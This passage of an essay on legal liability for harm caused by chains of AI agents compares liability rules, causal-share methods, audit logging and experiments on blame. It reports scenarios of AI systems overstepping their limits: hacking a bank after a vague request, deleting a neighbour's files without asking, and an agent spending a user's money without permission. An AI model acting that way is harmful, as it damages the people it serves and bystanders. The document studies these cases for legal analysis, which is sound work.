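All of these rules work best when someone's agent was defective or someone was careless. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* argues that harm from agentic systems usually comes from a combination of poor data, overbroad authority, ambiguous instructions and weak rules for referring problems to a person, rather than from a single defective action.

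The pack-size error could happen even if both agents do what their specifications require. Suppose the catalogue company's documentation defines "each" as one item on its price list, and that item is a pack of ten. The sales agent's developer tested the agent on dozens of catalogues in which "each" meant a single component. The buyer then receives 10,000 units. The seller ran its $2 check, but this error was among the 20% that the check misses.

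A jury might reasonably find that no one was careless. Under negligence law, the buyer would then bear the loss, unless it could undo the sale because the seller had innocently misdescribed what was sold. An outsider harmed by the chain would not have that remedy, because there would be no sale to undo.

Gabison and Xian suggest two ways courts might respond. If a system is too complex or opaque for anyone to explain what happened, a court may infer carelessness from the harm itself, which moves negligence close to strict liability. But that inference usually requires that the defendant controlled whatever caused the harm, and here each company controlled only one side of the misunderstanding. Or, if such failures became common, courts might classify the use of multi-agent systems as a risky activity and apply strict liability openly. That seems excessive for a chain that buys components,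 but less so for one that controls machinery.

A specification also describes how an agent behaves under its developer's tests, but agents may behave differently around other agents. Gabison and Xian warn that messages from other agents on a shared task can lead an agent to do things nobody anticipated, and that one confused agent can cause a cascade of failures in the agents after it.

One company could contribute to harm done by another company's agent. Suppose a data agent marks a pack size as "verified" without looking it up, and later agents skip their own checks because of the label. The company behind the data agent has then helped to cause any harm that results from the skipped checks. If the other developers could have foreseen this, good results from testing their agents in isolation would be a weaker defence.

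### Proposed rules for chains

Some lawyers doubt that chains of agents need their own rule. An essay in Lawfare describes calls for an entirely new legal regime as "technological exceptionalism", and argues that older frameworks have adapted to great changes with little overhaul. That argument is persuasive in the case of the seller that let its agent choose freely, since negligence law already covers it, but less so when nobody was careless or the victim can't find out who was involved.

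Srinivasan asks legislators to choose among three rules: a rebuttable presumption that the orchestrating agent's developer bears primary responsibility, joint and several liability, or liability divided according to fault. Other possibilities are to certify agents and set their duties at each hand-off, to adopt the enterprise liability Logue proposes for physical injuries, and to require insurance.

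To compare them, suppose the contract stands, a court allows a claim for financial loss, and a jury puts 40% of the fault on the buyer, 25% on the seller, 20% on the sales agent's developer and 15% on the catalogue company. Dividing the loss by fault alone would give the buyer $60,000 in three payments, one from each of the other parties.

| Rule | Who pays the buyer first | Who may bear the cost in the end |
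|---|---|---|
| Presumption against the orchestrating agent's developer | The sales agent's developer: $60,000, unless it rebuts the presumption | The developer, minus anything it recovers from the seller and the catalogue company |
| Joint and several liability | Whichever of the three companies the buyer chooses: $60,000 | Each company according to its fault, if all can pay |
| Certified delegation with fixed duties | The companies that broke a duty: $100,000 | The same companies |
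| Enterprise liability, extended to financial loss | The seller, the developer and the catalogue company: $100,000 | Whoever their contracts specify |
| Compulsory insurance | The seller's insurer: $60,000 | All insured companies, through premiums and claims between insurers |

*A presumption against the developer* gives the victim one company to look for. Gabison and Xian object that placing liability on the orchestrating agent alone gives nobody a reason to improve the agents below it. The developer could recover the cost by suing the catalogue company, but only if it can prove what the catalogue agent supplied and that company can pay.

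The presumption also does not cover the seller, which connected its agent to an open directory and ran no check. It suits delegation better than sales. The buyer's purchasing assistant found the seller's agent, just as the seller's agent found the catalogue, so a court would have to decide whether the assistant or the seller's agent was orchestrating.

*Joint and several liability* protects the buyer if one company is insolvent or can't be found. Critics often say it is harsh on minor contributors, and this objection is stronger here because a company in an open chain doesn't choose its fellow defendants. If the catalogue company charges two cents for each pack size, a $60,000 judgment would cost it the revenue from three million answers. It might respond by leaving the directory, or by answering only agents from companies it had approved, which would make chains less flexible but probably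 safer.

*Certified delegation* would work like the chip-card rule. The directory might require every data agent to give correct pack sizes, and every agent that fetches a pack size to check it against its own company's stock records. In the original example, the catalogue company broke the first duty and the seller broke the second. If the rule split losses equally, each would pay $50,000 and nobody would need to argue about percentages.

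Fixed duties could also cap the damage. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) notes that OpenAI's Operator agent reportedly spent a user's money without permission, and warns that the same failure might have allowed far larger payments. A spending limit binding every later agent in the chain would address that risk directly.

The main objection to certified delegation is that the victim gets nothing when every company performed its duties and harm followed anyway. A certifier that tests agents one at a time would also miss failures that arise only when they interact. Certifiers that compete for customers may apply lax standards. California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, would have gone further and given certified AI systems a rebuttable presumption against liability, which would have made a lax certificate more valuable. The directory's owner could certify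 the agents, but Gabison and Xian expect a platform's liability to depend on how much control it exercises, so the owner might prefer not to check them at all.

*Enterprise liability* works best for harm that arises without fault, because the companies pay however careful they were. If legislators extended Logue's version to financial loss, a buyer sure of full compensation would have no reason to review its orders. That drawback is serious where review is easy and useful, but minor where the victim was a bystander who could have done nothing, so the rule suits bystanders better than professional buyers. Legislators would also have to decide which companies in a chain count as the enterprise, a question that hardly arises with a single manufacturer.

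*Compulsory insurance* follows the British approach to self-driving cars. The insurer pays first, so claims are paid even if the company at fault has no money. Insurance could also encourage precautions, because if the seller's premium reflected its expected losses, installing the $2 check would cut the premium by up to $80 an order. But an insurer can set such a premium only if it knows how often a chain fails, and the chain may be different for every order. Many losses may also occur at once. If 500 sellers' agents relied on the same mistyped entry on the same day, and each order caused a $100,000 loss, insurers would face $50 million in claims.

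None of these rules is best for every chain. For the purchasing example, a presumption against the *deployer* of the orchestrating agent seems better than Srinivasan's presumption against its developer. The seller decided how freely its agent could choose, could have kept a list of approved suppliers at a cost of 40 cents an order, and is the only company the buyer already knows. The seller could rebut the presumption by showing that the developer had given it no way to restrict the agent's choice. Compulsory insurance would pay if the seller were insolvent. The seller or its insurer could then recover from the catalogue company, if someone had kept a record of which agent supplied the false pack size.

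## Can each agent's share in causing the harm be worked out?

To recover money from the catalogue company, the seller would need to show how much the false pack size contributed to the $100,000 loss. Researchers have several methods for calculating such shares, but companies often fail to record the facts these methods require about what each agent did and what would have happened otherwise.

### When several causes are each enough

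Courts usually begin by asking whether the harm would have happened if the defendant had acted properly. This is called the *but-for test*. The catalogue company's error is a cause under this test, because with the right pack size the purchasing assistant would have ordered 100 packs and nobody would have lost anything.

The test fails when two causes are each enough on their own. The standard example is a pair of fires, each large enough to destroy a house, that reach it together. If either fire had been absent, the other would still have burned the house down, so neither counts as a cause under the test. A similar problem can arise with agents. Suppose the sales agent asks three catalogue agents for the pack size and goes with the majority, and all three wrongly answer that a pack is one unit. If any one of them had been right, the other two would have outvoted it, so each company can truthfully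 say that its own mistake made no difference.

The best-known fix is the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test, which the legal scholar Richard Wright developed in the 1980s. Under this test, conduct is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that were together enough for the harm, and the rest of the set would not have been enough without it. Two wrong answers are enough to win the vote and one is not, so each of the three catalogue agents' answers was a necessary part of a sufficient pair, and all three agents are causes.

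The NESS test gives only a yes or no answer. In 2004 the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a *degree of responsibility*, equal to 1 ÷ (k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on the party in question. With three wrong answers, correcting one makes each of the others decisive, so k is 1 and each agent's degree is ½. If only two of the three had been wrong, each would already have been decisive and had a degree of 1. This reflects the sense that each party's responsibility shrinks as more parties contribute. But the degrees add up to 1.5 in the first case and 2 in the second, so they cannot be used to divide a loss.

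### Shares that add up

The *Shapley value*, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised to divide a group's joint earnings among its members, does not have this problem. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) uses it to divide responsibility for a harm when the results of each agent's actions are uncertain.

For any group of agents A, let v(A) be the probability of harm if the members of A do what they actually did and everyone outside A does whatever makes the harm least likely. An agent's contribution to a group is how much this probability rises when the agent joins. Its share is the average contribution over every order in which the agents could join:

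Share of i = Σ [ |J|! × (n − |J| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(J ∪ {i}) − v(J) ]

Here n is the number of agents, |J| is the number of agents in group J, and the sum covers every group J that leaves out agent i. The factorials give the chance that exactly the members of J come before i when the agents are put in a random order.

The method needs the assumption about outsiders because a group's own conduct does not determine how likely the harm is. Mu and Najib reason that everyone would, in retrospect, have wanted to avoid the harm, so they compare what happened with the best the outsiders could have done.

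In their example, two self-driving cars approach a junction in the snow. Neither brakes, and they crash. Braking would have failed to stop the first car 20% of the time and the second car 60% of the time.

| Cars that act as they did (no braking) | What the other car does | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Both | – | 1 |
| Only the first | The second brakes | 0.6 |
| Only the second | The first brakes | 0.2 |
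| Neither | Both brake | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |

Adding the first car to an empty group raises the probability from 0.12 to 0.6, and adding it to a group containing only the second car raises it from 0.2 to 1. These increases of 0.48 and 0.8 average 0.64. The second car's increases are 0.08 and 0.4, which average 0.24. The first car gets the larger share because it could have stopped more reliably.

The shares add up to 0.88 because a crash was 12% likely even with both cars braking, and Mu and Najib assign that 12% to nobody. They prove that the shares always add up to the avoidable part of the risk, that agents with identical contributions get equal shares, and that an agent whose conduct never makes a difference gets nothing. This method would give each of the three catalogue agents a third.

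### The order for 1,000 packs

The same calculation works for the purchasing order, taking the catalogue error as given. The buyer could have reviewed the order carefully, which catches 60% of errors, and the seller could have run its automatic check, which catches 80%. Neither did, so the error went through. It would have gone through 40% of the time with only the buyer's review, 20% with only the seller's check, and 8% with both.

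Buyer's share = ½ × (0.20 − 0.08) + ½ × (1 − 0.40) = 0.36

Seller's share = ½ × (0.40 − 0.08) + ½ × (1 − 0.20) = 0.56

The total is 0.92, which is the part of the risk that the two firms could have avoided. A court that used only these figures would assign $36,000 of the loss to the buyer and $56,000 to the seller, and would need another rule for the remaining $8,000.

These numbers look precise, but they depend heavily on which alternatives one allows.

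| What could have gone differently | Buyer | Seller | Another company |
|---|---|---|---|
| A careful review by the buyer, a check by the seller | 0.36 | 0.56 | – |
| The same, but the approval screen repeats the false pack size, so a review would catch nothing | 0 | 0.80 | – |
| The same as the top row, but a rerun proves that the seller's check would have caught this error | 0.30 | 0.70 | – |
| The catalogue company could also have supplied the right figure | 0.22 | 0.32 | Catalogue company: 0.46 |
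| The check would have worked only if its developer had built it and the seller had turned it on | 0.44 | 0.24 | Developer: 0.24 |

The last row is the most troubling for long chains. The buyer acts exactly as it does in the top row, but its share rises from 0.36 to 0.44 because the seller's safeguard now depends on two companies. The seller's own share falls by more than half, so a seller could reduce its share by spreading one safeguard over several firms.

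### Why a causal share is not yet fault

The calculation ignores what each precaution costs. With the seller's $2 check in place, the buyer's $40 review was not worth doing. If a court decides that due care never required the buyer to review the order, the review is no longer counted among the alternatives. The buyer's share is then zero and the seller's is 0.80.

The method also takes each party's abilities as fixed, so a party can lower its share through neglect. Suppose the buyer gives its staff so many orders that a review would catch only 39% of errors, the rate at which programmers fixed silent defects in the supervision experiment. The buyer's share falls to 0.23 and the seller's rises to 0.64. Similarly, a car with worn tyres would get a smaller share in causing a crash than one with good tyres. Including the earlier decision to overload the staff or not replace the tyres can correct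 for this, but someone has to choose how far back to go. Mu and Najib do not present their shares as a measure of moral responsibility.

Foreseeability is also missing. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) treat it as a separate condition in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*. They define a party's causal contribution as the probability of the harm as events unfolded, minus its probability if that party's decisions were neutralised and everything else stayed the same. This contribution counts towards responsibility only if the party should have foreseen that kind of harm. The standard is what a reasonably informed company in the same role would have anticipated, so a company does not reduce its responsibility by keeping poor documentation or skipping safety tests.

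This method sensibly separates cause from blame, but its causal half is the but-for test expressed in probabilities. In the purchasing example, it gives the buyer 0.60 and the seller 0.80, which add up to more than the whole loss, so the shares need rescaling. It handles the three catalogue agents less well than Shapley shares do, because it gives each a contribution of zero. All the responsibility would then fall into a remainder, which Hu and colleagues assign to institutions that could have closed the gap, such as those that set standards or certify agents.

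A causal share could still help a jury set percentages of fault, since it reflects how strongly each party's carelessness contributed. But somebody has to supply a probability for each group of parties, and few companies know how often even one of their own checks fails. The number of groups doubles with each extra party, so a chain of five companies has 32 groups and a chain of 20 has over a million.

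### What to record at each hand-off

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) set out five things an investigator needs from an agent's records and propose ways to measure them. The right-hand column applies each to the purchasing example.

| What the investigator needs to know | Measure | In the purchasing chain |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Share of relevant actions on record, and share of the necessary details kept for each | The exact question about pack size and the exact answer |
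| In what context | Share of the stages of the work on record | Retries, earlier answers the agent discarded, and the approval |
| Whether anyone broke a rule | Share of rules that the record can settle | Whether a large order had approval before it went out |
| Who was responsible | Share of actions with a complete chain back to their source | Who chose the catalogue agent, and for whom |
| Whether the record is trustworthy | A scale from 0 to 3 | Whether the seller could have edited its log after the loss |

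At level 0 of the trust scale, anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a trace. At level 1, nobody can delete or reorder entries. At level 2, each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so altering one breaks the chain. At level 3, digital signatures let an outsider check the record without relying on the company that kept it.

One missing detail can make the rest of a log useless. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that records an agent's call to a database but leaves out the query and the result. If the seller's log shows only that the sales agent contacted the catalogue agent, nobody can tell whether the catalogue agent gave a wrong figure or the sales agent misread a right one.

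The added delay is a weak reason not to keep detailed records. Nian and colleagues describe a tool that inspects each action before the agent carries it out and keeps signed records at level 3. It typically adds 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model takes between one and 30 seconds to respond. But the tool is more reliable at recording which agent acted than which agents passed it the task. It would record that the sales agent accepted the order but could miss how the false pack size reached that agent.

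Standard logging formats have a similar weakness. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) tested whether five leading language models could find the source of the fault in 216 generated runs. In each run, one component chose the wrong reference, later components followed it correctly, and the system changed the wrong record, much as a false pack size travels through a chain. With the full record, the best model named the right step 97% of the time and the worst 34%. With only the details that fit directly into common formats such as OpenTelemetry, the models could still tell almost every time that something had gone wrong, but they found the source at most 0.5% of the time. Removing just the record of what each component had chosen cut their success to zero. The runs were synthetic and all involved one type of fault, so the exact figures may not carry over to commercial chains.

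Zhu and Pu also gave the models records that fitted two sources equally well. Two of the five models named a single source every time, even when told to answer only if the evidence pointed to one. A court should be wary of an expert who relies on such an answer.

Records of the transaction alone can't establish foreseeability, so Hu and colleagues would also keep evidence of what each company knew, or should have known, before the harm. The catalogue company's unanswered complaints about pack sizes would be an example. They want companies to produce these records while the agent is working, so that somebody can step in before the harm becomes irreversible.

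If the logs are gone, investigators may still be able to tell from the text which agent wrote which part. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical pattern, like a watermark, in whatever each agent writes. In tests with four to six agents, it assigned between 82% and 87% of the text to the right agent. In a harsher test that removed every agent's identity, it identified the right agent only 22% to 24% of the time, compared with at most 4% for other methods. The method works only if the companies added the pattern beforehand.

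### Who was behind the agent, and what it was shown

A perfect log is of limited use if the agent it names can't be traced to anyone. Several projects aim to give agents identities that others can check. One works like the internet's domain name system, and another publishes verifiable descriptions of what an agent can do. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Binding Agent ID* that such schemes help people find an agent and confirm that it is valid, but do not tie its actions to a person who can be held liable. Most schemes rely on a secret digital key. Using the key shows only that someone has it, not who that is or which program is running.

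Lin and colleagues illustrate their alternative with an agent that buys a laptop from a merchant's agent. The user's biometric data unlocks the agent, and a public blockchain registry links the agent to its user. The agent then supplies a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows mathematically that the running program matches the registered one without revealing the program's private details. The merchant can therefore check whose agent it is and whether anyone has swapped its code.

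This suits a person with a shopping agent better than a company whose sales agent runs all night with nobody there to scan. Also, if the program calls a language model on another company's servers, a proof about the program does not by itself show which model answered. The scheme gives the seller someone to sue, but the catalogue agent could have a fully verified identity and still give the wrong pack size.

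The buyer has a different problem, which is proving what the sales agent told the buyer's assistant. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (De Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) grades the evidence that could support such a claim. The weakest is the assistant's own record of what it saw. An offer signed by the merchant is stronger, because the merchant can't later deny making it. An independent witness could capture the page as the merchant displayed it. Payment and delivery companies can confirm the amount paid or that a parcel arrived, but not what the merchant promised.

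The study examined the websites of four large merchants, with a specific purchase in mind at each. For every term clear enough to judge, the evidence was the agent's own record, and the study found no signed offer before the point of purchase. Two pages on one airline's site differed on what a customer gets back after cancelling within 24 hours. The study is small, with one visit to each merchant and one AI assistant rating the evidence. It also stopped before the checkout, so a signed confirmation might have appeared later, but that would be too late for an agent deciding whether to buy.

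A signature shows that a merchant made a statement, but not that the statement was true. That would be enough for the buyer of the 10,000 units, which wants to prove that the seller described a pack as one unit. The components in the buyer's warehouse prove that the description was false.

### Can software find the mistake?

Even with complete records, someone has to work out which agent and which step made a task fail, which researchers call *failure attribution*. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first widely used test of it, called Who&When. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems, and were initially unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. At best, language models matched the final labels 53.5% of the time for the agent and 14.2% for the step.

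The experts looked for a "decisive error", a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If there were several, they chose the earliest. This is the but-for test again, and it has the same flaw. If three catalogue agents give the same wrong answer, correcting only one of them changes nothing, so no error counts as decisive.

Results have since improved a good deal. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final result and traces it back through hand-offs and through numbers or phrases that recur in the log. An investigator might trace the false pack size in the same way. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the method found the right agent in 69.6% of the Who&When cases and the right step in 46.2%. With the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, it found the right step in 46.7%, the best of the eleven methods compared. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based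 Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also reports the best step accuracy on Who&When for its own method, which was not among the eleven.

Better models account for part of the progress. Claude Sonnet 5.5 found the right step 28.3% of the time when it read the whole log at once. Luo and colleagues also gave the models the correct answer to each task, whereas the 2025 figures average tests with and without it. Having the answer is realistic in the purchasing dispute, because by then everybody knows that a pack holds ten. Long records remain much harder. On failures averaging 156 steps, the method found the exact step 23.6% of the time and came within five steps 36% of the time.

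Those results depend on what the investigator can see. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared full records with records of only each agent's output. Without the agents' inputs and configuration, accuracy in identifying the agent at fault fell from 62% to 51%, and accuracy in identifying the step at fault fell from 28% to 16%. Partial records are normal in a chain that spans several companies, since the seller sees the catalogue agent's answer but not its instructions or database. Letting the investigating software rerun parts of the task slightly raised the best method's step accuracy, from 30% to 33%.

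The highest scores come from artificial failures. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failures, each made by inserting an error into a successful run. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small, fast program on such examples, and it found the exact step of the error in 90.9% of new ones. On naturally occurring failures from Chen and colleagues' benchmark, the same approach reached only 27.1%, even after training on other cases from it.

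| Failures | Method | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 2025 | Zhang and colleagues | 14.2% |
| Who&When, 2026 | Luo and colleagues | 46.7% |
| Long records, averaging 156 steps | Luo and colleagues | 23.6% |
| Natural failures with full records | Chen and colleagues, with reruns | 33.3% |
| Inserted errors | Duan and colleagues | 90.9% |

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) gives a reason to distrust scores on inserted errors. In two of the systems in Who&When Pro, a simple program that read each step on its own picked out 95% to 100% of the errors. In one system, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the inserted error, so always choosing the last step with any reasoning was correct 99.7% of the time. Models trained on those examples scored almost perfectly, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after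 the error.

The program that Duan and colleagues built also did poorly on agent software it had not seen in training. It found the right step in 49% of cases, about the same as always blaming the last step. Courts will often deal with chains that no program has been trained on.

The labels depend on a view about who ought to answer for a mistake. Zhang and colleagues blame the earliest decisive error, which in the purchasing example is the catalogue agent's. If a later participant had the job of catching an early mistake and missed it, Chen and colleagues blame that participant, who in the example would probably be the employee who approved the order. The same log is consistent with both answers. Programs trained on the two sets of labels would therefore identify different parties as responsible, the catalogue company under Zhang's labels and the buyer under Chen's, and each program could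 score well on its own test.

These benchmarks also use agents that work together on one task, and none tests logs from a buyer and a seller who each want to blame the other. An American civil claim generally has to be more likely true than not, so a program that names the wrong step more than half the time cannot prove a claim by itself.

Such programs are more useful for narrowing a search. On one set of natural failures with about nine steps each, the three steps that Duan and colleagues' program ranked highest included the real error 78% of the time, compared with 35% for a random choice. An investigator could then rerun the agents from each of those steps, many times if their behaviour varies, and record how often a correction prevents the loss. This would give the probabilities that a Shapley calculation needs. The employee who approved the order can't be retested in the same way, because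 they now know what went wrong. The buyer's catch rate would have to come from other evidence, such as the share of planted errors its staff had caught before the loss.

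## Whom do people blame when a person and an autonomous agent both contributed?

A jury dividing the buyer's $100,000 loss will probably rely on intuition, not Shapley values, to settle on percentages such as the 40% for the buyer, 45% for the seller and 15% for the catalogue company in the earlier example. Judges rely on intuition too. Carro and Lagnado (2026) point out in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* that decisions about legal causation often rest on common sense. Experiments on how people blame humans and machines therefore give some idea of what courts might do.

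### When the AI chooses the means

Carro and Lagnado ran five online experiments with people in the UK and the US, 50 in the first and about 160 in each of the others. Participants read a scenario in which a widely used AI system hacked hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank and caused millions of dollars in losses. In the third experiment, the hacker was instead a person who had been talking to the AI system. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it had caused the loss, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. They also estimated how likely the loss would have been without that party.

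In the first experiment, a user called Henry Brown asked the AI to "generate money quickly", and the AI worked out by itself that it could do this by hacking. Participants rated the AI's blame at 78 and Brown's at 45. The second experiment varied how much Brown had decided.

| What Brown did | Blame on Brown | Blame on the AI | Brown as a cause | The AI as a cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told the AI to make money by hacking the bank | 87 | 47 | 82 | 62 |
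| Asked the AI to make money quickly | 50 | 74 | 51 | 80 |
| Only told the AI that he wanted funds for a political campaign | 49 | 73 | 48 | 78 |

Participants blamed Brown much less when the AI chose the harmful means, but their blame hardly changed when the AI also chose the goal. In the third version, he had not asked for anything, yet his average blame rating was still 49. But participants disagreed so widely about him that their ratings were more spread out than if they had picked numbers at random.

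Autonomy alone does not explain the steep fall, because the first version described Brown as a malicious user who wanted the theft, while the second gave him an innocent aim. The employee who approved the order for 1,000 packs fits neither description. They agreed to a specific harmful act but did not want the harm.

The but-for test did not determine how participants divided blame either. When Brown ordered the hack, they thought the loss would have been about as unlikely without him as without the AI, but they blamed him almost twice as much as they blamed the AI.

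### When the person and the AI swap roles

The third experiment reversed the roles. When the AI told Brown to hack the bank and he did it, participants rated his blame at 87 and the AI's at 57. Brown received about the same blame for obeying the order as he had for giving it.

When the AI told him only to make money quickly and he chose to hack, he received 94 and the AI 26. Readers can therefore compare the same conduct by a person and a machine.

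| Conduct | Blame if a person did it | Blame if an AI did it |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the vague instruction | 50 | 26 |
| Chose to hack the bank and did it | 94 | 74 |

The person received 20 to 24 points more blame than the AI in either role. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free than a human to depart from its instructions. That is plausible, but they did not measure how much control participants thought each party had.

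If the same holds in commerce, a jury might judge a human sales clerk more harshly than an AI sales agent for accepting an order ten times too large. A seller could then look better for having replaced the clerk with an agent, unless the jury attributed the agent's conduct to the company behind it.

### Adding a developer, and splitting the AI in two

In the fourth experiment, the story included the AI's developer. In the version where Brown ordered the hack, the developer had learned from its own tests that the system could suggest attacks on banks, but released it anyway to beat competitors. Participants rated Brown's blame at 88, the developer's at 78 and the AI's at 49. In the version where Brown made only the vague request, the developer had not tested the system properly. Participants rated the developer's blame at 82, the AI's at 68 and Brown's at 36.

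With the vague request, blame on Brown was about 13 points lower than in the story without a developer, while blame on the AI did not change significantly. Brown was blamed less even though the new story gave him a fault of his own, leaving the AI unsupervised while he went grocery shopping. Participants readily blamed a company, although some philosophers fear a "responsibility gap", in which nobody is answerable for what an autonomous system does.

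The fifth experiment divided the AI into a language model, which worked out the steps, and an "agentic tool", which carried them out. When the request was vague, participants gave the tool 79 for blame, the language model 70 and Brown 28. Brown had received 50 when the story presented the AI as a single system. Participants rated each party separately, so they could have blamed both components without blaming Brown less.

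If these ratings were shares of a total, Brown's would fall from 40% to 16%. A person who starts a chain of agents may therefore seem less important the more agents a lawyer describes, even if the person did the same thing. The seller could accurately tell a jury about a sales agent, a directory and a catalogue agent that each contributed to the mistake. The buyer could reply, just as accurately, that the seller had deployed one sales system that accepted a bad order.

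This tactic would probably help the seller more than the buyer. The seller gave its agent a general goal, similar to Brown's vague request, while the buyer's employee approved a specific order. When Brown explicitly ordered the hack, splitting the AI made no difference, and he still received 93.

The evidence for longer chains is thin, however. Carro and Lagnado tested two components of one system, not agents from several companies. They also compared separately recruited groups, whose average ages were about 38 and 45. Only the story with the single AI mentioned Brown's political campaign, but this probably explains little of the difference, because Brown was rated 45 in the first experiment, which did not mention the campaign either.

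### Where the software's share of the fault goes

A jury can't assign blame to software, although a participant in an experiment can give it 79 points. Nguyen and colleagues tested what people do when they can't blame the software. They recruited 199 Americans online as mock jurors, and each judged two of four invented accidents, all of which cost the victim $100,000.

One accident quite closely resembles a dispute over agents. The owner of an electronics shop manages a web server that he shares with a neighbour who runs a restaurant, but he ignores advice to label the files and back them up. The neighbour asks an AI system to fix his slow website, without mentioning that the server also holds the shop's data. The AI finds the disk full, assumes that old order records are irrelevant and deletes them without asking, although most of them belong to the shop.

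The experiment had three rounds. In the first, participants divided the fault by percentage among the victim, the AI's deployer, its user and the AI itself. In the second, the researchers told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. The third round added a liability rule and a calculator that turned the percentages into dollars.

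Among the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks for both accidents, 36% assigned the AI some fault for at least one. They did so more often when it had clearly contributed. The AI received some fault in 37% of answers about the deleted files, compared with 10% of answers about a diet plan that had come with a suitable warning.

Participants also disagreed about how an AI relates to the company that deploys it. One participant assigned 65% of the fault for the deletion to the AI and none to its deployer, which had not been directly involved. Another blamed both because the AI could delete only what the deployer's settings allowed. Participants who thought the AI systems they used every day were more capable of planning or feeling were at most slightly more inclined to blame the AI.

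In the second round, for example, one participant answered questions about a leaked manuscript. An author emailed an unpublished novel to a friend, who uploaded it to an AI system for feedback. The deployer trained the system on the upload, the system later reproduced long excerpts for strangers, and the author lost a $100,000 book deal.

| | Author (victim) | Deployer | Friend (user) | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
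| First answer | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| If the deployer took over the AI's whole share | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| If the other three shares grew in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Actual second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Nguyen and colleagues measure "blame leakage" in two ways. The absolute measure compares the participant's second answer with the shares that would have resulted if the deployer had taken over the AI's 15%. On this measure, the author's share is 15 points too high and the friend's 10. The proportional measure adjusts for the three remaining shares having to add up to 100%, which would make each share grow even if the participant's view of the three had not changed. On this measure, the author's share is still 13 points too high and the friend's about 4. Under pure comparative fault, the author's recovery would drop from $90,000 to $75,000, although the author's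 conduct had not changed.

Another participant started with the same percentages and ended with 12%, 47% and 41%. That answer counts as leakage on the absolute measure but not on the proportional one.

Of the 97 answers that had given the AI some fault, 73% showed leakage to the victim, the user or both on the absolute measure. On the proportional measure, which excludes two answers that had put all the fault on the AI, 27% did. The 73% is the relevant figure for anyone who thinks a deployer should answer for its software as an employer answers for an employee. But it includes people who only rescaled their earlier answer, so the 27% is better evidence that people actively shift blame towards victims and users.

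Real jurors would not go through the first round, because the software never appears on the verdict form. Reassigning the AI's share may have led some participants to divide the fault differently than if they had split it among people and companies from the start.

### Do jurors adjust fault to change the payout?

In the third round, two-thirds of the participants learned one of four rules with a threshold at which a small change in fault can greatly change the payout. These rules were contributory negligence, a 50% bar on the victim's recovery, joint and several liability, and joint and several liability only for a defendant with at least 51% of the fault. The other participants learned rules without such a threshold.

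Participants who had learned about a threshold moved a share of fault across it in only 10 of 258 answers (3.9%), compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) in the group that had not learned about one. None of the four rules had a clear effect on its own, but together they raised the proportion of answers on the side of the threshold that favoured the victim by about 4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6).

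Those who crossed a threshold did not mention the money in their explanations. One raised the deployer's share from 10% to 51%, exactly enough to let the victim collect everything from the deployer, and justified this by assuming that the deployer had led the user to believe the manuscript would be safe, which the story did not say. Another cut the victim's share from 50% to 49%, just enough to avoid the bar, and gave the same reasons as before. A judge reading these explanations would be unlikely to spot the payout's influence.

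Thresholds may still affect juries despite the low numbers. Many participants had no reason to cross one. With the 50% bar, only about 40% of the second-round answers put the victim at between 50% and 70%, the range where the researchers expected the bar to tempt people. The survey also reminded everyone of their earlier answers, which probably encouraged consistency. The confidence interval for the 50% bar runs from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 12.5. The result is therefore compatible with the pattern in real verdicts, where juries in states with a 51% bar less often put most of the fault on the victim.

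Nguyen and colleagues use both sets of findings to support their proposed exception. It would apply joint and several liability when two or more parties carelessly deployed or used a generative AI system and unintentionally caused a single harm that a court cannot divide. They infer from the rare crossings that jurors would be unlikely to invent fault for a careful deployer just to get its money. They also point to Nevada and Oregon, which generally use several liability but keep joint and several liability for some harm from hazardous substances.

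The exception would only partly help the author in the manuscript case. If the friend has no money, then under the participant's second answer the author would collect $30,000 from the deployer under several liability and $75,000 under the exception. The author would still lose $15,000 because that answer increased the author's own share of the blame. In 23 of the 97 answers, blame moved only to the victim, and the exception would not help those victims. Nguyen and colleagues also accept that the exception could burden small companies.

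The exception would help the purchasing firm if the seller were insolvent and the catalogue company were not, but it would not protect the firm from a jury that put too much weight on the employee's click.

### Cars with two drivers

The closest evidence on that click comes from research on cars that a person and a machine drive together. Awad and Levine (2020) report five studies in which a car kills a pedestrian. The car has a main driver and a backup driver whose job is to correct the main driver's mistakes, and either can be a person or a machine. In the most relevant version, both make a mistake: the main driver fails to steer away from the pedestrian, and the backup fails to step in.

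*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an early version of the research, gives the average ratings below from the first study, which had 786 participants. Each figure combines ratings of blame and causal responsibility.

| Main driver | Backup driver | Rating of the main driver | Rating of the backup |
|---|---|---|---|
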